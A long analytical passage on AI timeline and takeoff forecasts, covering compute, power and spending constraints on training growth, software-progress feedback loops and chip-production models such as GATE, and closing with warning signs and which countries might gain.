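Her estimate for software progress was too low. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* puts it at 30% a year and the actual rate at 200%. She relied mainly on a study of image recognition, in which the computation needed to match a 2012 system had halved about every 16 months. She then assumed slower progress for transformative AI, partly because researchers can't directly optimise for a goal that nobody has reached.

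That error explains most of the difference between her date and current forecasts. According to Astral Codex Ten, effective compute has to grow about a trillionfold (twelve orders of magnitude). This would take 22 years at the 3.6-fold yearly growth that Cotra expected, and 12 years at 10.7-fold, the rate that the analyst John Crox took from Epoch AI's data and companies' plans. Correcting only Cotra's software rate would have shortened the 22 years to 13. Removing all progress in computing per dollar from Crox's rate would lengthen the 12 years only to 13.

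The blogger Nostalgebraist objected that Cotra's model was little more than an assumption that Moore's law would continue. Astral Codex Ten replies that AI now seems likely to arrive before Moore's law breaks down, so the assumption hardly mattered. Both can be right, because if the price of computing halves every 2.5 years, it falls 16-fold in ten years but 4,096-fold in thirty. A date around 2030 therefore depends much less on better chips than Cotra's 2050 date did. If AI takes until the 2040s, Nostalgebraist's objection will matter again.

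### Can training compute keep growing?

In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that by 2030 chipmakers could supply enough processors for a training run of 9 × 10²⁹ operations, with a range from 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰. That range corresponds to 20 million to 400 million Nvidia H100s, and to runs 5,000 to 300,000 times larger than GPT-4's.

Progress so far fits that estimate. The largest training run identified in Epoch AI's latest summary was xAI's Grok 4, released in mid-2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. If training compute grows fivefold a year from there, runs would reach the bottom of the range in late 2028 and the central estimate in early 2030. But developers now publish little about their largest models, so outsiders can't check whether training compute is still on trend. Chip sales are growing fast enough to supply a run that large, if one developer could get a large share of the chips.

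Power looks like a tighter limit. Suppose a developer trains for a year with Nvidia's Rubin processors running at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed. A run of 10²⁹ operations would need about 2 million processors and 7 to 9 gigawatts. A run at the central estimate would need 18 million processors and 64 to 82 gigawatts. Today's largest AI data centres are close to one gigawatt. More efficient chips, shorter number formats and training across several sites would all help, but the bottom of the range seems much more achievable by 2030 than the middle.

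Spending is likely to slow growth at around the same time. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, so they can grow faster than the industry for a while by taking a larger share. If their computing power quadruples each year while the world's total triples, their share will double in about two and a half years and reach roughly 80% within five.

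After that, they can grow only as fast as the industry. Suppose total spending on AI chips and data centres is $1 trillion in 2027, as Epoch AI suggests it might be, and computing per dollar improves by 30% a year. Fourfold annual growth in computing would then cost about $3 trillion in 2028 and more than $9 trillion in 2029, or roughly 9% of the world's output. Epoch AI thinks growth like that would be feasible only if AI were already speeding up economic growth dramatically. It doesn't expect progress to stop, because even constant spending adds chips every year and the chips keep improving.

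Longer training runs will also stop adding to the growth in training compute. On current trends, Epoch AI expects the largest runs to last a full year by around 2029, with a 90% interval from 2026 to 2036, and considers longer runs unlikely. A developer who trains for several years would finish with outdated chips and methods. Epoch AI credits longer runs with about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, which is more than the one-fifth share implied by the rates in the table.

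Investors may hesitate too. They prefer to increase spending in steps and check the returns, and each step takes longer as projects grow from renting chips to building power stations and fabs. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that every tenfold increase in a developer's computing power adds about a year to this wait. It calculated that this would delay the first trillion-dollar computing cluster from about 2030 to 2035.

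The philosopher Toby Ord expects a slowdown for a different reason. In Tremlett and Ord (2026), *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, he argues that steady gains in ability take exponentially more computing, whether developers spend it on initial training, on reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) or on letting a finished model work for longer. He expects extra computing to contribute about half as much to AI progress as before, with "appreciable slowing in 2027+". He accepts that a new way of using computing power could extend the trend, as new kinds of transistor extended Moore's law.

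The slowdown hasn't reached the leading developers' budgets. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (November 2026) reported that Anthropic's spending on computing was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. The case for a slowdown late in the decade is still strong, because it rests on how large these budgets would soon become.

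### How a slowdown changes the odds

Nobody knows how much effective compute advanced AI will take. Suppose a forecaster thinks the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere in the next 20 orders of magnitude (a range chosen for illustration), so that each tenfold increase has a 5% chance of crossing it. At current rates, effective compute grows about 15-fold a year, so the chance of crossing the threshold is about 6% a year. If growth in training compute fell to 50% a year while software kept improving threefold a year, the chance would fall to about 3%. If software progress also slowed in proportion, it would fall to 1.5%.

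Whitfill and colleagues argue that if computing power grew more slowly, software progress would slow in proportion, because researchers need computing power for the experiments that lead to better methods. They apply this to METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that an AI can complete with a 50% success rate. In their model, halving the growth rate of computing power halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

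Whitfill and colleagues tested one part of the model on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in size but use nearly the same methods. Time horizons rose similarly with training compute in both families, although the gains tapered off for the largest models. They don't consider this result decisive.

Under OpenAI's own spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028, AI that can succeed at month-long tasks half the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. If it has to succeed 80% of the time, the delay would be seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown.

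The delay also depends on how fast AI improves before then. In Whitfill and colleagues' trend, time horizons double every seven months, but since 2024 they have doubled closer to every four. At that pace, AI would be able to do month-long tasks by about the start of 2028, and the slowdown would hardly delay this.

The forecasts of the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, have the same shape. When the group rebuilt its model for *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), slower growth in computing power and staff delayed superhuman coding by only about a year. Eli Lifland, one of its forecasters, gave a median of mid-2032 for AI that can replace a developer's whole coding staff, with a 10% chance by mid-2027 and a 90% chance by 2085. He therefore put 40% of the probability in the five years before the median and 40% in the 50 or so years after it. The group told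 a reader that such long tails are partly due to slower growth in computing power and staff in later years.

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that by spring 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, had moved his median for the same milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. This shift, which followed three months of new evidence and modelling, was larger than the one the expected slowdown in inputs caused in the group's model.

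### Could software make up the difference?

Better software could offset the slowdown if AI speeds up research. Suppose AI doubled the pace of software progress, so that efficiency rose ninefold a year instead of threefold. Effective compute would then still grow 15-fold a year even if training compute grew only 1.7-fold. In most of the AI Futures Project's simulations, software already contributes more than half of the progress towards advanced AI.

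The evidence for such a speed-up is mixed. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* cites a survey in which some Anthropic researchers said AI had more than doubled their productivity, but also a METR experiment in which people overestimated how much AI was helping them. The group now expects AI to help less before it can do all the coding, which pushed the group's forecast back by about two years.

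Whitfill and colleagues' model can't settle the question because it assumes AI research labour doesn't drive progress. When they added human researchers to the model, halving the growth of computing power still slowed the time horizon's growth by 45%. But that estimate assumes the number of researchers keeps growing 1.6-fold a year, and AI could increase research labour much faster.

### What different chip futures would change

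The table applies the 5% chance per tenfold increase to several futures, starting from the end of 2026. In the baseline, training compute grows fivefold a year until the end of 2028, then about 50% a year, with 15% from more chips and 30% from better ones. The low end of each range assumes that software progress slows in proportion to the growth of training compute, and the high end assumes that software efficiency keeps tripling every year.

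| Future | Training compute, end of 2030 | Training compute, end of 2040 | Chance of advanced AI by 2030 | Chance by 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 56x | 3,100x | 15–18% | 29–51% |
| Computing per dollar stops improving now | 20x | 80x | 11–16% | 16–43% |
| A chip shortage brings the slowdown forward a year | 17x | 930x | 10–16% | 25–48% |
| Chip output grows 25% a year from 2029 | 66x | 8,500x | 15–19% | 33–53% |
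| Chip output doubles every year from 2031 | 56x | 790,000x | 15–18% | 50–63% |

The percentages depend on the invented 20 orders of magnitude, so the differences between rows are more useful than the percentages themselves. If price-performance stalls completely, the chance by 2030 is 2 to 4 percentage points lower and the chance by 2040 is 8 to 13 points lower. If Moore's law ended for transistors, the chances would fall less, because designers could still improve the chips made from them.

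By 2030, a shortage does about as much damage as a stall, but its effect doesn't keep growing and would disappear by 2040 if chipmakers later caught up. Forecasters who expect advanced AI before 2030 should therefore watch supplies of memory and processors more closely than the roadmap for new transistors.

A faster build-out would make almost no difference by 2030, since the fabs would open too late. By 2040 it could matter more than anything else in the table. But chip output would probably double every year only if AI and robots were already doing most of the work of building fabs and their machines. The last row is therefore a weak reason to expect advanced AI sooner, because it assumes AI is already close to that level in 2031.

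## How would faster chip and factory growth change takeoff?

Faster growth in chips and factories would matter most if better software can't keep AI progress accelerating by itself. If software can, much of the takeoff could be over before a new fab opens. The best recent estimate is that the feedback from AI improving its own software is still too weak to sustain itself, but that estimate is shaky.

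### Three loops

Forethought distinguishes three ways AI could speed up its own progress. In the software loop, AI does the research of AI companies to find better ways to train and run models. In the chip technology loop, it does the research and design work of firms such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML to make each chip better. In the chip production loop, AI and robots make more chips, and their work includes building the fabs and mining the raw materials.

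Forethought expects AI to take over software research first, then chip research, then chip production. Software research happens entirely on computers, and AI companies can collect training data from their own staff. Chip research is more varied and needs physical experiments, while production also needs capable robots.

| | Software | Chip technology | Chip production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | about 3 months to train a model, less to improve a finished one | many months | years |
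| Doublings of output per doubling of input | 1.2, range 0.4–3.6 (data, then adjusted) | about 5 (data) | at least 1 (reasoning) |
| Chance that this loop alone would accelerate (judgement) | 50% | 65% | 80% |
| Chance with the faster loops running too (judgement) | – | 75% | 90% |
| Possible growth in effective compute before physical limits (rough estimate) | 10¹³ | 10⁶ | 10⁵, or 10¹⁴ with solar power from space |

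Only the estimates of returns to software and chip research are based on measurements. The software estimate starts from efficiency gains in several kinds of program. The chip estimate is the historical figure, which overstates what AI labour alone would achieve. For production, Forethought instead reasons that doubling the number of robots doubles how many they can build. None of the probabilities account for regulation or war.

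The estimate that chips could improve a millionfold looks too high for ordinary chips. Ho and colleagues' central estimate is that energy efficiency can improve at most 470-fold. The remaining factor of at least 2,000 would have to come from much cheaper chips or a different kind of computing.

A loop accelerates if doubling its input more than doubles its output. Suppose better software lets a company run proportionally more AI researchers on the same chips, and the first doubling of software efficiency takes two months. With 1.2 doublings of output per doubling of input, each later doubling takes 11% less time than the one before, and a thousandfold gain takes about 13 months. With 0.8, each takes 19% longer, and the same gain takes just over four years. (Forethought equates a thousandfold gain with the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4.)

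Even with AI doing the office work, a fab would probably need about two years to reach full production. In the first case, the thousandfold gain would come almost a year earlier. In the second, software would have produced about seven of the ten doublings by the time the fab's chips began arriving in quantity, and those chips would help with the rest.

New chip designs fall in between. Forethought says a fab can start making a finished design within weeks, but at recent growth rates it takes about a year to make as many AI chips as already exist. Research at ASML takes longer to have an effect, because somebody has to build the improved machine and install it in a fab.

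The loops could also shorten each other's delays. In Forethought's fastest scenario, software improves at least a millionfold within months, and the resulting AI finds quicker ways to make chips and build fabs. In its two slower scenarios, AI far beyond human ability arrives only after long delays and a large industrial expansion. Forethought thinks the slower scenarios have received too little attention.

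### Would a fixed supply of chips stall the software loop?

Researchers in AI need chips to test their ideas. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used 10% of its research computing on final training runs in 2024 and the other 90% on experiments. If ten times as many researchers share the same chips, each can run only a tenth as many experiments. Researchers that are AIs also need chips to run on, which leaves fewer for experiments.

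This is the weak-links argument applied to research, so the same formula gives the largest possible speed-up. Another estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite puts researchers' salaries at about a third of the cost of developing a model. If computing is the other two-thirds and its supply is fixed, unlimited thinking would speed up research by at most:

1.5^(σ/(1 − σ))

Here σ measures how easily thinking can replace experiments. The speed-up is limited to 1.5-fold if σ is 0.5, 3.4-fold if it is 0.75 and 38-fold if it is 0.9. There is no limit if σ is one or more. Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ in AI research, but Cunningham and colleagues describe the result as inconclusive, so the speed-up could be anywhere from minor to enormous.

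One reply comes from *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2025), which points out that doubling the efficiency of algorithms allows twice as many experiments on the same chips. The limit would then rise as software improved.

That works if small experiments remain informative. If researchers have to test ideas on models nearly as large as the best ones, and the best ones keep growing, the number of useful experiments might not rise. Cunningham and colleagues think it is unclear whether larger training runs need larger experiments. They also cite evidence that training methods have improved about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. If that is right, some software progress depends on having more chips.

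### Is the feedback strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues avoid needing σ by asking how much each improvement in AI has added to research. They measure AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They call progress self-sustaining if it keeps accelerating without any growth in outside inputs such as chips or human researchers.

Doubling software efficiency raises a model's score by about 4.5 points. By one estimate, software efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so doubling efficiency again takes about twice the research effort. For the loop to sustain itself, those 4.5 points must therefore double research effort, so each point must add about 15%.

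The actual figure is at most about 9% per point. Engineers at Anthropic said in a survey that its Claude models had made them four times as productive. Claude's score had risen 16 points since February 2025, when AI's benefit to engineers was not clearly above zero, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers probably overestimated. If they were only twice as productive, the figure would be 4%.

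Even a true fourfold gain for engineers would produce a smaller gain in research, because research also needs experiments. If labour is a third of research effort and σ is one, the research gain is about 3% per point.

The 15% threshold is also uncertain because it assumes that software efficiency triples each year, and one of the estimates that Cunningham and colleagues list is tenfold. A tenfold rate would lower the threshold to about 7%, below the 9% implied by the engineers' survey but above the other two figures. The threshold would be higher than 15% if total research effort is growing faster than threefold a year, and OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used for internal AI coding rose 100-fold in six months. "Not yet" is still the better reading of this evidence, but Cunningham and colleagues think the feedback is getting stronger and don't rule out a self-sustaining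 acceleration soon.

An acceleration might also be brief or narrow. If a piece of software already runs at half its maximum possible speed, AI can at most double its speed. AI might also get much better at programming and mathematics, where it can check its answers, without getting much better at the less predictable work of running a construction site. In that case, a software takeoff would do little to speed up fabs.

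### What takeoff models assume about chips

**Tom Davidson's compute-centric model**, which Open Philanthropy published in 2023, measures AI progress by effective compute. In the model, AI automates more tasks as it improves, which raises investment and speeds up both software and chip research. According to *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson forecast that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. AI significantly beyond human ability would follow within another year. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* describes an online version that lets users change the assumptions.

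A much simpler calculation shows how chips affect a model of this kind. Suppose the takeoff needs 10,000 times as much effective compute (a number chosen for illustration) and growth rates stay constant. The fast software rate is three years of recent progress in one year. That was Davidson's central estimate in 2025 for a software explosion, according to 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*.

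| Case | Software gain a year | Training compute gain a year | Length of takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent rates | 3x | 5x | 3.4 years |
| Computing per dollar stops improving | 3x | 3.5x | 3.9 years |
| Computing per dollar improves twice as fast | 3x | 7x | 3.0 years |
| No growth in computing | 3x | none | 8.4 years |
| Fast software, no growth in computing | 27x | none | 2.8 years |
| Fast software, computing grows as now | 27x | 5x | 1.9 years |

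Better chips alone change the result by only about five months in either direction. Stopping all growth in computing adds five years, unless software accelerates enough to compensate. The fifth row assumes that software can accelerate that much without more chips for experiments, which contradicts the compute-bottleneck argument.

***GATE***, Epoch AI's economic model, gives chips a larger role. An imaginary planner divides investment between chips, research and ordinary capital, then divides the resulting computing power between training models and running them. More training increases the range of tasks AI can do, and more chips for running models increase the number of AI workers, so a shortage of chips slows growth in both.

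Switching off chip improvement in *GATE* would make growth in computing much more expensive. If computing has to grow 50% a year and each dollar's worth of chips improves by 30% a year, spending on chips has to grow only 15%. Without that improvement, spending has to grow 50%, or 3.3 times as fast. *GATE* assumes that the extra cost of expanding computing rises with the third to fifth power of speed, so this extra cost would be about 40 to 400 times as high. The planner would presumably accept slower growth. Faster fab construction would lower these costs. But *GATE* leaves out technological progress outside AI, so it doesn't capture robots and factories that become easier to build.

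**The software-hardware model** of Davidson, Halperin and two other economists asks when growth becomes explosive, meaning that it keeps accelerating. Their 2025 version reduces the question to one condition:

0.5 × general research + production + software research + 5 × chip research > 1

Each term is the share of that work that AI does. If AI did all software research and nothing else, the total would be exactly one, the borderline. If it also did 5% of everything else, the total would be 1.33, with most of the increase coming from chip research.

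Chip research matters more if returns to software are lower. In data from a chess program, software research had a weight of 0.83 instead of one. With that weight, if AI automated all software research and 5% of everything else, the total would be 1.15. Leaving out chip research would reduce the total to 0.90, too little for explosive growth, while doubling AI's share of chip research to 10% would raise it from 1.15 to 1.40.

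The weight of five is the same historical figure as before, so it is probably too high for AI labour alone. With a weight of one, the 1.15 would fall to 0.95. The 2025 version also ignores construction time and assumes that one input can always substitute for another, so it is of little use for estimating how soon new fabs would help.

The newer version, *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), simulates full automation of software research with 5% automation elsewhere. In the simulation, growth becomes infinite within six years. The paper finds that bottlenecks don't prevent this if AI takes over tasks quickly enough.

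In *AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a software explosion comes first and industrial growth follows. 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, uses it as the example of a faster takeoff, with an intelligence explosion lasting 3 to 12 months and then an accelerating industrial explosion. Its example of a slower takeoff is *GATE*, in which chips and robots drive most of the takeoff over 5 to 20 years.

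Faster hardware growth would mostly shorten the industrial stage of a takeoff like *AI 2027*'s, because the first stage could happen on existing chips. In 80,000 Hours' illustration, making three years of software progress in one year turns 10 million AI workers into 270 million. Doubling the number of chips would then only double that number. But without robots, 80,000 Hours expects progress to gradually stop once extra thinking is no longer useful.

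80,000 Hours suggests that converted car factories could make 100 million to a billion human-sized robots a year. That is probably far too high for the first few years, since Denain and Rivière estimate only 5 to 10 million after three years of surging demand.

Industrial growth could accelerate even if the software loop is weak. Trammell and Korinek find that machines able to do all production work would raise growth dramatically even if they did no research, whereas automating research alone might not. A weak software loop would delay the industrial stage, because people would take longer to develop capable robots.

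### Warning signs

If takeoff has to wait for chips and factories, outsiders should be able to see it coming. Chipmakers order EUV machines more than a year ahead, and fabs and power stations are hard to hide. Machinery output grows first in Damon Binder's model of the transition, so orders for machine tools would be an earlier sign than electricity use.

Large orders wouldn't be enough evidence, though. ASML already expects more orders than it can fill in 2027 and 2028 because of ordinary demand for AI chips. Stronger evidence would be suppliers such as Zeiss expanding several times faster than they ever have, with robots doing much of the work.

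A software takeoff could be nearly invisible outside AI companies. The public knows about the 100-fold rise in OpenAI's use of AI coding only because OpenAI announced it. Cunningham and colleagues want AI companies to publish how fast their software efficiency is growing, how they divide research spending between staff and computing, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. These figures would reveal a takeoff earlier than construction sites would, but companies have commercial reasons to keep them private.

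### Which countries would gain?

Forethought expects a software explosion to favour the United States, which has most of the leading AI companies and computing power. Better chip technology would also give influence to Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. If progress depended on factories, the advantage could shift to countries that build quickly, such as China and Saudi Arabia. Forethought thinks authoritarian governments might do better at this stage because they can approve projects faster.

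Small differences in growth rate would matter a great deal. Suppose two countries have industries of equal size. One doubles its industry every 18 months, while the other starts expanding a year later but doubles every 12 months. The second country catches up three years after the first started expanding, and three years after that its industry is twice as large.

Forethought's podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?* discusses whether a country could lose the race to advanced AI but still win the industrial race. It suggests that having twice a rival's GDP could be equivalent to a 30-year technological lead, enough for military dominance. An economy growing 2.3% a year takes about 30 years to double. But a larger economy doesn't necessarily have better technology, because it could make more of the same things.

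There are other reasons to doubt that the advantage would shift. A country with much better AI could use it to design factories and direct their construction, which might make up for slower permits. Democracies have also built quickly in emergencies, as the United States did during the Second World War. And a fast builder would still need chips to run its robots. China makes many parts for humanoid robots, but it can't buy ASML's EUV machines, so its industry might grow quickly until it ran short of chips.

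Local opposition could slow construction in the United States even if the national government wanted to build. Cunningham and colleagues report that it led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Such opposition would matter little in a software explosion lasting less than a year, since the chips would already be running, but it could decide where the next generation of data centres and fabs goes during a five-year industrial expansion.
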